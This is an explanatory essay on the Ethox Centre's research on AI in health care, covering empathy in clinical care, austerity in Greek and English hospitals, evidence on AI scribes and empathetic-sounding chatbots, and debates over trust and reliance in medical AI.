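# The Ethox Centre on AI in health care: empathy, trust and the clinician's role

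## The Ethox Centre and its account of good care

The Ethox Centre is a bioethics research centre in the University of Oxford's Nuffield Department of Population Health. Its staff carry out research, teach, and advise health professionals, medical researchers and policy makers on ethical problems. According to the department's *The Ethox Centre*, the centre tries to stay close to practice and especially values work that combines empirical research with ethical analysis. Its researchers therefore interview doctors and patients as well as analysing what doctors owe their patients.

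The Ethox Centre's *AI Ethics and Health* describes three strands of work on AI. In research ethics, the Centre's researchers examine whether respect for persons, justice and scientific integrity are upheld when AI is used on health records, biobanks and genomic data. This strand also covers the "AI Scientist", a system that does research itself. The clinical-ethics strand covers how AI affects clinical decisions, professional responsibility, trust and empathy. Its researchers combine philosophical argument with studies of clinicians, patients, developers and regulators, and aim to produce practical guidance. The global-health strand is about fairness and power between and within countries, particularly in low- and middle-income settings.

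Ten people work on this programme, including the centre's director, Michael Parker, and doctoral students. Two of them, Xaroula and Angeliki Kerasidou, have written together on public trust in health data and on epistemic authority, meaning a source's claim to deference because it is better placed to know. Xaroula, whose full first name is Charalampia, has a background in science and technology studies and came to Ethox in 2022 after leading a project on ethical AI in health care at Lancaster University, according to the Ethox Centre's *Charalampia Kerasidou*. Angeliki is an associate professor of bioethics.

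Angeliki Kerasidou first studied theology and planned to become a biblical archaeologist, as she recalls in the University of Oxford's *Tackling the biggest questions in healthcare AI*. A master's course in science and religion took her to Oxford around the time of the human genome project, and she moved into bioethics, working first on reproductive cloning and then on embryo research. She later advised an international malaria genomics project and led two studies of how government spending cuts affected the ethics of health care. Much of her later writing on AI is easier to understand in light of those two studies. With the social scientist Michael Morrison, she now coordinates an Oxford network on AI in health and care.

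### What a competent clinician has to be able to do

Under medical paternalism, the doctor decides on medical grounds what is best for the patient. Patient-centred care replaced that ideal with one in which the patient's needs, values and preferences guide clinical decisions. Its usual procedure is shared decision-making, in which patient and clinician decide together, drawing on the clinician's medical knowledge and the patient's values and circumstances. For example, medical knowledge alone is not enough to decide whether an operation that may add some months of life is worth several weeks in hospital.

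In *The need for empathetic healthcare systems*, Kerasidou, Bærøe and colleagues (2020) accept shared decision-making as a corrective but find its account of the relationship between clinician and patient too limited. They argue that a clinician can learn little from a patient's stated preferences without some understanding of the person who holds them, and that clinicians should be able to voice their own health-related values. They therefore prefer a "relational" model, in which clinician and patient recognise each other as people.

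This model is based on empathy, compassion and trust. Empathy means understanding and sharing another person's feelings and perspective without mistaking them for your own. Compassion is the desire to help that comes from empathy. Trust means depending on someone you believe to be competent and well disposed towards you, while accepting that they could let you down.

The account of trust goes back to *Trust me, I'm a researcher!* (Kerasidou, 2016), which sets three conditions: the person who trusts is knowingly vulnerable, believes that the other bears them good will, and trusts freely. Good will separates trust from reliance, which needs only predictable behaviour. The third condition is a little hard to apply to medicine. Someone who arrives by ambulance has not chosen the doctor, and on Kerasidou's view an act is not an act of trust if there was no real alternative. But she distinguishes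 trusting behaviour from a trusting attitude, so presumably the ambulance patient can still have the attitude.

Kerasidou (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust*, says that medical competency includes "relational moral competency", which makes kindness part of the clinician's job. In patient-centred care, the right decision fits the patient's needs and values as well as the medical facts. A clinician who cannot see the situation from the patient's side therefore cannot reliably tell which decision is right, even with a good diagnosis. Patients also have to put themselves in the clinician's care, and they have full reason to do so only if the clinician has good will as well as skill. Trust comes from the patient, so the clinician's part must be to deserve it.

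The argument seems right, but it supports the understanding half of empathy better than the feeling half. A doctor might work out what a patient fears and wants without sharing any of it. The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further, arguing that empathy can lead people to act immorally and that a cooler, rational compassion serves better. Kerasidou (2019), in *Empathy and Efficiency in Healthcare at Times of Austerity*, responds by citing the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that Bloom confuses feeling someone's emotions with understanding them. That reply doesn't entirely fit her own definition, which usually includes sharing feelings too. In a 2016 paper, however, she and a colleague treated the sharing of feelings as part of sympathy, which they regarded as a risk to good care. By 2020 she had made it part of empathy.

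She also cites research linking empathetic care with more satisfied patients, better adherence to treatment and better health outcomes. This research is a reason to want empathy even if one rejects the philosophical argument, though much of the evidence is correlational.

### Doctors' feelings, and doctors' time

In *Making space for empathy* (2016), Kerasidou and Ruth Horn, both at Ethox, argue from the published literature and have no participants of their own. They discuss emotional labour, the work of handling one's own feelings as part of the job, and complain that the medical profession demands empathy from doctors without considering the strain it puts on them.

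Kerasidou and Horn take the case for detachment seriously. Detached doctors keep their objectivity, studies have tied over-identification with patients to over-treatment, and a doctor who breaks down in tears leaves the patient to do the comforting. But detachment can become indifference, and few doctors stay unaffected by regular contact with suffering and death, even if they hide it. Empathy is supposed to be the middle way, since an empathetic doctor engages with the patient's feelings while keeping them distinct from his or her own. Support for this work has existed since the 1950s, when London general practitioners began meeting in "Balint groups" to discuss difficult cases. Doctors rarely use it, which Kerasidou and Horn blame on lack of time and on stigma, because colleagues see open emotion as weakness.

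The weakest part of their argument is the claim that doctors who suppress their feelings are more likely to burn out. They cite a study in which more distressed medical students scored lower on empathy, but the distress could just as well have reduced the empathy. This hardly affects the practical conclusion, because exhausted doctors need time and support in either case.

The interview studies turned out to be about time. The first took place in Greece, where the lenders who bailed out the state required deep cuts in public spending. Hospital budgets fell by 30 per cent. Meanwhile, patients who could no longer afford private care moved to public hospitals, where admissions rose by 24 per cent between 2009 and 2010. For *You have to keep fighting* (Kerasidou, Kingori and Legido-Quigley, 2016), Angeliki Kerasidou interviewed 17 doctors, three nurses and two pharmacists in five places on the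 Greek mainland in 2014.

The doctors and nurses said that talking with patients was the first thing to go. One doctor described having to tell patients that they had cancer with no privacy and no time to discuss it. An emergency nurse compared the work to a factory, with five minutes for each patient. Another nurse had noticed that hellos and goodbyes were disappearing. They also bent rules to keep up their standards. Doctors could treat the uninsured only in emergencies, so one hospital labelled routine dialysis an emergency to keep providing it. When a check-up needed ten tests but the rules allowed only five per prescription, a doctor would prescribe the five most expensive and leave the patient to pay for the others. These are professionals describing their own conduct, and nobody interviewed their patients or managers. Still, one of them volunteered that they were becoming "inhumane",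 which people who only wanted to look good would probably not have said.

The English study is the more useful of the two because its interviews show how the pressure from austerity worked. Between February and November 2017, Kerasidou and Patricia Kingori interviewed nine doctors and seven nurses in three accident and emergency (A&E) departments. Kerasidou's paper on empathy and efficiency and *Austerity measures and the transforming role of A&E professionals* (Kerasidou and Kingori, 2019) both came from this study, so they count as one body of evidence.

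The government had let the budget of the National Health Service (NHS) grow much more slowly than before, and had cut social care and mental health services. Elderly and mentally ill patients with nowhere else to go came to accident and emergency (A&E), which staff began calling "Anything and Everything", and stayed there because the wards had no free beds. A price cap on agency workers from 2015 made gaps in the rota harder to fill. One nurse reported being six nurses short on a morning when every bay was full.

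A&E departments also faced a four-hour target, which required them to discharge or refer 95 per cent of patients within that time. Hospitals that missed their targets could lose money, so managers watched the dashboard that tracked patients through the department, and staff prioritised the tasks that were measured. They got medication and paperwork done but dropped the caring. "We are choosing what to do because we can't do it all," one nurse told Kerasidou. Another spoke of having to "nurse the target". A doctor described sending a patient who needed a neck scan home in a special collar, to return the next day, and was uneasy about having put patient flow ahead of clinical care. An experienced nurse said younger colleagues were very empathic but simply could not act on it.

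The staff objected to using a measure of time as a measure of care, but they did not want to return to working without targets. They thought the four-hour rule had shortened waits, and some had used it to get resources from hospital managers. One nurse called a new protocol for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, "fantastic for the patient", then described trying to meet it for six septic patients at once while seven others waited.

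Kerasidou and Kingori concede that sixteen interviews is a small number. Kerasidou adds that people with strong views on austerity may have been more likely to volunteer, and the information sheet had mentioned austerity by name. Nobody measured empathy before and after the cuts, so the study does not show how far it fell. It is much better evidence of how the cuts could reduce empathy. Senior doctors interviewed for *Empathy as a silent art*, a study by another group, also reported that production requirements reduced their capacity for empathy, in the short and the long term.

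### Can a health system be empathetic?

Empathy courses will not do much if capable, well-meaning staff cannot act on their empathy, yet such courses were the usual remedy. After the public inquiry into failures of care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, the NHS put much of its effort into recruiting and training compassionate staff. Kerasidou looked instead at the system they worked in.

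Her first attempt, *Empathy in the healthcare system* (Kerasidou and Horn, 2018), compared public with private provision. Kerasidou and Horn argue that public systems make it easier to see things from a stranger's point of view because they rest on solidarity, the recognition that people depend on one another. Private systems rest on individual liberty, which permits concern for others without requiring it. They acknowledge that they are comparing ideal types. The comparison also fits poorly with the interviews, because the staff who talked about conveyor belts worked in the NHS, which is about as solidaristic as large health systems get, so how care is funded cannot be the whole explanation.

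Kerasidou and colleagues give a better account in their 2020 paper, where they define an empathetic system as one whose structure and organisation create the conditions for empathetic interactions "in a non-arbitrary way throughout the whole service". The definition excludes a hospital with only one gentle ward, or a service where the nurses have time for patients but the doctors do not.

They then separate three levels. The micro level is where patients and clinicians meet. The meso level is the single institution, where managers settle rotas, budgets and daily routines. The macro level is national policy. National goals shape what hospital managers can do, and managers' decisions determine how many minutes a nurse has. Their example is American insurance, which pays for drugs and procedures but not for attending to emotional needs, so a hospital that wants its doctors to attend to those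 needs has to act against its own financial interest.

Their proposals follow the same levels. Governments should name empathy as a goal and include it when they assess services. Senior staff should be accountable for it, and staff should have an easy way to report conditions that hinder it. Care should also be accessible and affordable to everyone who needs it. They admit that cost-effectiveness and fairness are also legitimate aims and may conflict with empathy. They mostly leave open how to balance these aims, which is a real gap, given that the four-hour target was an attempt to treat patients better.

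An obvious objection is that only persons can be empathetic, because empathy involves understanding and sharing feelings, and a hospital trust has no feelings. Kerasidou and colleagues reply that institutions can be moral agents with moral characteristics, but they say that defending this claim falls outside their paper and point to other work. In her 2016 paper on trust, Kerasidou had argued that an institution that makes decisions and acts as one body has a moral character that cannot be reduced to the characters of its members. Her *Trustworthy Institutions in Global Health Research Collaborations* (2021) treats trustworthiness as a moral characteristic of institutions.

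This does not fully answer the objection. An institution can keep or break its word, so it is natural to call it trustworthy, but it does not follow that it can share anyone's grief. The definition does not require that, however. Under it, a system is empathetic because of what it lets people do, much as a diet is healthy because of its effect on the eater. Read this way, the claim does not depend on a theory of collective minds, but "empathetic" then means one thing for a nurse and another for a health service. Equipment such as software could likewise help make a system more or less empathetic without having any empathy itself.

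### Three kinds of medical AI

The software comes in three main kinds, which differ in their position between clinician and patient. A decision-support system gives the clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation for a particular patient. It might flag a suspicious mole in a photograph or an irregular rhythm in a heart trace. The clinician decides what to do with the output, and the patient may never know the system was used.

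Note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, record the consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note, which the clinician should check before it enters the record. They take over typing and, in their basic form, provide no advice on diagnosis or treatment.

Some patient-facing chatbots do triage by asking about symptoms and suggesting how urgently the person needs care, and from whom. Others answer questions about an illness or a treatment. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a review of research on the subject, counts triage chatbots among the systems that health services increasingly use. Kreitmair (2025) notes in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* that clinics are also adopting chatbots to take on part of the clinician's role in the encounter. During that part, the patient may be talking only to the chatbot.

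## Will AI make room for empathy, or replace it?

Eric Topol, an American cardiologist, argued in his 2019 book *Deep Medicine* that AI could take over much of doctors' routine work and leave them more time for patients. That year he also led the Topol Review, which advised the NHS on preparing its staff for digital technology. The Topol Review wrote of "the gift of time" and expected it to strengthen the bond between patient and clinician. Machines would do routine tasks and some of the diagnosis, and people would provide empathy, which the review called a human skill that AI cannot replicate.

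IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, took 40 seconds to analyse a patient's data and suggest options, compared with about 20 minutes by hand. Lord Darzi's 2018 review of the NHS estimated that handing repetitive and administrative tasks to AI could save up to 10 per cent of running costs. It also described a future in which bedside robots would help patients eat, wash and dress. The benefits projected in the Darzi and Topol reviews depended to some extent on the same freed time, since time that the NHS converts into savings cannot also go to patients.

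### Kerasidou's questions and the pessimists' answer

Angeliki Kerasidou had already studied how one drive for efficiency displaced empathy in A&E. In her 2020 article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, she asks whether AI might do the same. She begins by arguing that older medical tools extend a doctor's senses, as a stethoscope extends hearing and an X-ray machine extends sight, whereas AI extends reasoning and decision-making. She therefore regards AI as another "morally relevant actor" in the consultation.

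Kerasidou also argues that saved time will go to empathy only if the people who control that time still want empathy, which Topol takes for granted. She points out that patients and health systems might come to value accuracy and efficiency more than empathy and judgement. Medicine would then move away from specifically human skills, however much time the software saved.

Kerasidou then considers software that takes over the empathetic work of finding out what matters to the patient. Software with a single value built in would get this wrong. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall gives the example of Watson, which ranked treatments by disease-free survival although some patients would choose palliative care over further treatment. Kerasidou agrees with McDougall that such systems must allow for different values, because otherwise algorithms would bring back the paternalism that doctors gave up.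 But if programmers achieve this, a machine could fit the treatment to the patient without anyone empathising. Kerasidou asks whether empathy would then still be a professional value, or "another technology to be written into code and optimized".

She does not answer the question. Optimised empathy might improve patients' health, or it might reduce the clinician-patient relationship to a set of functions. People might also change their idea of empathy to fit the machines. She raises questions more than she makes predictions, and ends by asking what kind of health care society ought to promote. This makes the article hard to refute, but her approach was reasonable in 2020, when there was little to observe.

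Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley, who published in the same year, predict that health systems will fill the saved time with more patients and more tasks because they have a financial incentive to do so, which is strongest in for-profit systems but also exists in public ones. Topol had seen this danger and called on doctors to organise and demand that nobody use the time to fit in more patients. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that doctors can achieve this, at least in the United States, where they think the profession has a poor record of winning reforms such as universal basic health care.

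In 2023 Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and two colleagues published a review of this literature. From the 4,848 records they found, they kept 45 papers, most of them speculative because few hospitals had yet adopted the tools. They concluded that how saved time is used depends largely on how much a health system values empathy relative to efficiency, and that this is mostly an empirical question. They also noted that in one optimistic paper, the hope that AI would give radiologists more time for patients conflicted with a proposal that radiologists take on treatment as well.

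The review proposes that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them, and that medical schools should teach students both to work with AI and to relate to patients. The first proposal is sensible but doesn't address the pessimists' worry, since a tool that only assists can still be a reason to book more patients. Kerasidou's own findings in A&E weaken the case for the second, because staff there already had empathy but lacked time. Sauerbrei and colleagues partly recognise this, and say that AI will help only where the system already supports empathy.

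Whether AI gives doctors more time with each patient depends heavily on how appointments are scheduled. Suppose a note-taking tool saves a GP two minutes on each of 20 consultations, or 40 minutes a day. If the practice keeps the same appointments, the doctor can give each patient two more minutes of attention. If the practice manager uses the 40 minutes to add up to four ten-minute appointments, the original 20 patients get no extra time.

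A UK government press release on AI note-taking reported that A&E departments could see more people and that clinicians could focus more on the patient during an appointment. At St George's, a London hospital that piloted the technology in its emergency department, it halved paperwork and saved each clinician 47 minutes. The hospital's *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients* describes this saving as "the equivalent of one patient per shift". This is close to what Sparrow and Hatherley predicted, although the extra patient in a crowded A&E also needs care and may have been waiting for hours.

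### Where the saved minutes went

The largest study of AI scribes so far found that they saved much less time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the scribe cut note-writing by 16 minutes and total time on the electronic record by 13 minutes. Some of the time saved on notes probably went to other record work, such as answering patients' messages. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

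Clinicians with a scribe also delivered about half a visit more per week than expected from the comparison with their colleagues. In the raw figures, their weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, but their colleagues' fell slightly further.

This only weakly supports the pessimists. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of note-writing and gained a whole visit per week, so bigger savings did go with more patients. But primary care clinicians saved about as much time without a significant rise in visits. Half a visit is also too short to absorb all the time saved. A clinician with three eight-hour clinic days would spend about 40 fewer minutes a week on the record, and half of a 30-minute visit takes only 15 minutes. Nobody tracked how clinicians used the remaining time.

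The study is also a limited test of the prediction, because none of the five health systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. Sparrow and Hatherley worry about what managers will do once they have to justify the cost, and the best data here cover only the first five months. The estimated extra revenue was $167 a month per clinician, which could easily tempt a hospital to ask for more visits. In a commentary published with the study, researchers at the American health insurer Kaiser Permanente warned that health systems which rely on visit numbers "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" (quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*).

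At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so keener users may have skewed the results. Lukac and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* by randomly assigning 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use one of two scribes or work as usual for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Yet the DAX group's work exhaustion scores improved at least as much as the Nabla group's.

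So the relief can't have come only from saved time. It may have come from not having to listen and type at once, or from not having to write up half-remembered notes in the evening, but the trial tested neither explanation. The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the larger study's senior author similarly said the time savings were unlikely to account fully for the lower burnout found in other studies.

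Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled three studies and found that AI scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout. They rate the certainty of this finding as low because the studies were few and followed early adopters who had volunteered. They calculate that the effect at another hospital could range from a steep fall in the odds to an almost fourfold rise. They also stress that clinicians now have to check the software's drafts, which is also tiring.

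It is harder to say whether patients got more attention. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six American health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. The clinicians also rated their ability to give patients undivided attention about two points higher on a ten-point scale, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. Their rating of how easily they could add urgent patients to the schedule rose by half a point. These results are encouraging for Topol, but the study had no control group and the clinicians rated themselves.

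*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, gives more direct evidence. Documentation fell from 36.3 to 11.2 per cent of the encounter, and the encounter did not become significantly shorter, which left more time for other things. But the simulation did not include the pressure that real clinics may face to use the saved time to see more patients.

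On this evidence, scribes make doctors' work somewhat less exhausting and probably let them attend better during the visit. They don't yet free enough time to transform the relationship between doctor and patient, and hardly anyone has tested what happens when a hospital reclaims the saved time. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the researchers want longer studies at several institutions that also measure the quality, costs and experience of care. To settle this dispute, such a study should randomise whole clinics, requiring some to protect the saved time and letting the others schedule as they like. After a year or more, researchers would compare the number of visits, the minutes of conversation and patients' ratings of empathy. If the unprotected clinics had added visits without lengthening conversations, Sparrow and Hatherley would be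 right.

### Chatbots that sound more empathetic than doctors

Topol's division of labour also assumes that machines can't do the empathetic part. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. They found 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals, and in 13 of them the raters judged the chatbot's replies more empathetic. Both exceptions were in dermatology. The average gap was about two points on a ten-point scale. A second meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found a similarly large gap.

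The raters in the 15 studies were clinicians, students, laypeople or "patient proxies", never the patients who had asked the questions. They judged only written text. One study turned the chatbot's answers into speech for patients in a hospital reception, but its raters read a transcript. In six studies the questions came from Reddit and other public forums, and only two studies had clinicians replying to their own patients with access to their records.

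The choice of rater can change the result. In a study of questions about lupus, patients reading in English clearly found ChatGPT more empathetic than the rheumatologists, while patients reading in Chinese saw no significant difference. Rheumatologists' ratings showed the reverse pattern. Most studies asked raters for a score on a single question. Jeremy Howick, one of the review's authors, wrote in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that the raters had used validated tools, but according to the review, only one study used them.

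Even so, 13 out of 15 is a lot, and nearly all the studies used models that are now several generations old. The finding is probably real for written replies to strangers. Length may partly explain it, since two of the studies suggest that chatbots seem less empathetic when they have to be as brief as a busy clinician. Howick also blames the health care system, in which doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records and must follow set protocols. In his view, the system has made doctors behave like bots and should not be surprised when chatbots seem more empathetic. Kerasidou's account of A&E is similar. Howick fears that AI will end up supplying the empathy while exhausted humans do the technical work, which he calls "exactly backward".

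Howcroft and colleagues suggest that a clinician could write the reply to a patient and then use software as an "empathic enhancer" to improve its tone. Kerasidou's question about writing empathy into code was speculative in 2020, but their suggestion is a practical proposal for doing it. A patient who received such a message would learn little about whether the doctor had understood how they felt.

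In almost all of these studies, the raters did not know which replies came from AI. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues on online emotional support, in which people rated AI-assisted replies as more empathetic than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once they learned where the replies came from. *Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues randomly gave patients scenarios of in-person care, AI-assisted care under a doctor's oversight, or care from AI alone. Patients in the AI-only group reported less trust and satisfaction and were less willing to return. However, they were responding to a description, and people who use such a service might feel differently.

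Wagner cites similar research on touch, in which people found a human's touch more comforting than a robot's even when the physical stimulation was identical. One explanation is unfamiliarity, which should fade as people get used to machines. Another is that people want a particular person to have noticed them, and value the words or touch only as evidence of that. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would explain why the same message loses value when people learn that an AI wrote it.

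### Whether machine empathy lacks something that matters

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that the usual objection to machine empathy, that software feels nothing, sets a higher standard than health care normally does. Clinical definitions usually require understanding the patient's feelings and being able to communicate that understanding, and a chatbot can plausibly do both. On this view, what counts is whether the patient is helped, and few people would send away a comforting nurse because she was tired and felt little that evening.

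This reply succeeds against anyone who accepts the cognitive definition. Kerasidou's own definition includes sharing the patient's feelings, so a chatbot still doesn't meet it. But her argument for making empathy part of a doctor's competence depended mostly on understanding the patient. If software could do that as well, she would need another reason to require doctors to share the patient's feelings.

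Wagner gives a different reason, which does not rest on feelings alone. He describes care as responding to a patient's needs as they change, treating the patient as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interprets those needs. His example is a patient who leaves hospital and gets automated messages asking about pain, fever and medication. The system may catch warning signs and sound kind, but nobody in the exchange notices what the patient leaves out, and nobody can be held responsible for misreading an ambiguous answer.

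This seems the better objection, though it is narrower than it first looks. A hospital could make a named nurse responsible for the messages and have her ring any patient whose answers seem odd. Wagner accepts that AI may be defensible and useful when a human remains answerable in this way, and his argument is against systems that replace the caregiver. The messages are a loss if the hospital would otherwise have rung every patient, but they may well be an improvement if it would have rung nobody.

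Those who say that only the benefit to patients counts have not yet shown that benefit. The 15 studies measured how replies sounded to observers, and Howick points out that none measured harm, such as a missed warning sign or bad advice in a warm tone.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, designed an experiment that separately varies whether a chatbot or a physician wrote a reply and which of them the reader believes wrote it. Researchers could get better evidence by using this design over months with patients who have asked their own questions, and by recording anxiety, adherence to treatment and missed diagnoses as well as empathy. If patients who know they are talking to a machine do as well as those talking to a clinician, the practical case for human-only empathy will be much weaker.

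Wagner could accept that result and still object, because a patient can do well without anyone being answerable to them. No trial can settle how much that matters. But he also predicts that health services which rely on such systems will gradually come to see care as merely following the right procedure, which is close to what Kerasidou feared in 2020. Researchers can check this by tracking whether hospitals that introduce automated check-ins keep the staff who used to make the calls.

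## Should patients trust medical AI or only rely on it?

Patients trust doctors for both their skill and their goodwill. In her 2020 article, Angeliki Kerasidou asked what happens to that trust when software provides some of the skill. A doctor who passes on a computer's risk estimate may be as kind as ever, but the patient now also depends on software, which has no goodwill towards anyone. The patient could keep trusting the doctor, start trusting the software, or trust the company that built it.

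### Why nobody can demand trust

In the late 2010s, British policy makers worried that the public did not trust AI enough. Governments and companies wrote codes of ethics, partly to win that trust. Xaroula Kerasidou, Angeliki Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* (2021) that this effort was misdirected. Surveys from 2017 and 2018 had found that people were largely positive about AI in health care but worried about profiteering and weak regulation, which reassurance does not fix.

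The philosopher Annette Baier observed that nobody can accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. People either trust the speaker already or need a reason to. A voluntary code of ethics is a poor reason because it is a promise, and promises mean little from a company people don't yet trust. Trust also makes people vulnerable. Doctors have always asked patients to accept some vulnerability, but they have professional duties and can be held to account. AI developers have no comparable tradition. Legal scholars have also found that English liability law seems to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians liable for software defects.

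The main example in the paper is care.data, an English scheme from 2013 to reuse GP records for research and other purposes. People objected to the commercial use of their records, doubted that the companies involved cared about the public good, and worried about their privacy. NHS England eventually withdrew the scheme, and it became a standard example of what can happen when a project loses public trust. Xaroula Kerasidou and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because people had given their reasons for objecting and nobody took those reasons seriously. In their view, better publicity would only have been an attempt to persuade people to accept a decision that others had already made.

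In a 2023 paper on data governance and public trust in the NHS, the two Kerasidous ask why people who trust the NHS distrust its data deals with companies. They trace this distrust to a change in the NHS's purpose. Successive governments have wanted it to produce wealth as well as health, which makes it less clear what public good it is supposed to provide. If the Kerasidous are right, better data security would not be enough to restore trust.

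Their 2021 proposal is to establish reliance before trust. Reliance requires only predictable behaviour, and a company that faces penalties has a selfish reason to behave predictably. Governments would set binding rules, independent bodies would enforce them, and everyone would know who was responsible when a tool failed. Trust might grow later, once companies had earned it.

It is not obvious how that last step would work. If a company behaves well to avoid a fine, its behaviour is poor evidence of good will. Angeliki Kerasidou has herself described trustworthiness as "self-motivated and self-regulated", which suggests that regulation cannot produce it. Perhaps a company could earn trust by going beyond the law, for example by publishing a fault before anyone else finds it. But binding rules would be worth having even if trust never followed, because they would protect patients.

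### Can anyone trust a machine?

Joshua Hatherley holds that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, explain the difference by comparing a bridge with a colleague. A bridge that collapses has failed, but a colleague who lets you down has betrayed you, because the colleague had a commitment and could have kept it. Software has no commitments, so in Hatherley's view asking people to trust it is confused.

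Andrea Ferrario and colleagues keep the word "trust" but give it a much less demanding definition. On their account, trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while doing less to monitor and control the things that make it reliable, and it does not require good will.

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) discusses a program that sorts chest X-rays. It writes the report itself when it classifies a scan as normal, and sends all other scans to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it flagged 99.8 per cent of the abnormal scans and cleared 36.4 per cent of the normal ones. The program saves radiologists time only if they don't recheck the scans it clears.

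Hanhart and Zohar adopt Ferrario's definition and conclude that, if trusting means checking less, teaching clinicians to trust AI means teaching them to drop the checks that made it reasonable to rely on it. They would reserve trust for those who can answer for a tool, such as the developer, the regulator and the hospital. They think clinicians should rely on the output for a particular patient only as far as they can validate it.

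That is a good rule for a doctor who is looking at the same scan as the software, but it doesn't fit the X-ray program, which exists so that no doctor has to look. The hospital could still have a radiologist read a random sample of the cleared scans every month to catch any drop in accuracy after a change of scanner. It would still be monitoring the program, but less, which is consistent with Ferrario's account and much safer than blind faith.

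Georg Starke and colleagues went further in 2021 and defended trust in medical AI, an argument that Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) discuss in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*. Starke argues that this trust can be indirect, just as people who say they trust a bridge often mean that they trust its designers and builders. Whether to trust a system depends on the person, the risks, and the system's reliability, competence and "intentions". The intentions come from its makers, so judging them means looking at conflicts of interest, openness, and whether the training data represent the patients.

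This account usefully draws attention to things a record of accuracy would not show, such as a developer who earns more when the tool recommends more scans. But Hallowell and colleagues find it unclear how a system's intentions relate to those of its designers. They also ask whether being able to predict a tool's performance is the same as trusting it. If a company hid a fault, the company, not the tool, would have betrayed the patient, and Hatherley could readily agree with that.

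Much of this dispute is therefore about how to use a word. The two camps have moved closer together on the practical question of whether anyone should try to increase trust in AI. Starke and Ferrario were among the 18 experts behind the 2025 consensus paper, which concludes that institutions should focus on using AI in a trustworthy way rather than on increasing trust, partly because marketing can raise trust without improving the tool. Starke and colleagues admit that their panel was biased towards people who find the idea of trust in AI useful, which makes its conclusion more striking.

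### Does reliance only move trust to the regulator?

Most patients cannot inspect a tool or judge its test results, so they can reasonably rely on it only if someone competent has checked it and will act when it fails. Xaroula Kerasidou and colleagues give this job to independent and accountable governments and international organisations. Patients then have to depend on those bodies, so a critic could say the proposal only moves trust from the company to the regulator.

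This objection is largely true, but shifting trust to a regulator is still worthwhile. A regulator has a duty to protect patients, does not profit from selling the tool, and can be held to account by courts and parliaments. Trust in medicines works in much the same way, since most people who take a drug have never read the trials behind it. The objection does show that reliance cannot fully replace trust, because patients still have to trust people they will never meet.

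Angeliki Kerasidou's later work accepts this. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2023) still hold that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but they allow "trustworthy AI" as an indirect way of talking about the people and processes behind a tool, which is very close to Starke's point about the bridge. They also argue that people could see a partnership between the NHS and a company as trustworthy because a trustworthy institution oversees it, even if the company never develops an interest in the public good.

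They also suggest that building users' own values into a tool could indicate trustworthiness. This is less convincing, because a company might build in whatever values help sell the product. Patients would still benefit from the design but would learn little about the company's motives.

### What clinicians and parents expect

Hallowell and colleagues studied software that looks for signs of rare genetic diseases in photographs of patients' faces. In March and April 2019 they interviewed 20 people, mostly clinical geneticists and data scientists from a consortium that works on these tools. From the interviews they distinguished trust in the people who use or build a tool (relational trust) from trust in the knowledge it provides (epistemic trust).

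The interviewees thought that testing and use would build epistemic trust in the software. One doctor trusted the stethoscope after using it for nearly 40 years. Another wanted a good randomised trial of the software, like one for a new heart drug. A data scientist suggested running the software alongside existing methods for a time, and expected difficulty when it disagreed with the doctor. A geneticist can point to a patient's ears or eyes as evidence for a diagnosis, but the software might give only a probability, such as 83.2 per cent.

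The interviewees were more suspicious of companies. One doctor mostly avoided commercial work so that families would never doubt that their child came first. Another interviewee distrusted the big technology companies but had never closed a Facebook account. Hallowell and colleagues call this "trust-like behaviour", which people show when they have no reasonable alternative. So a hospital can't assume that patients who use a tool trust it, particularly if refusing would mean a longer wait.

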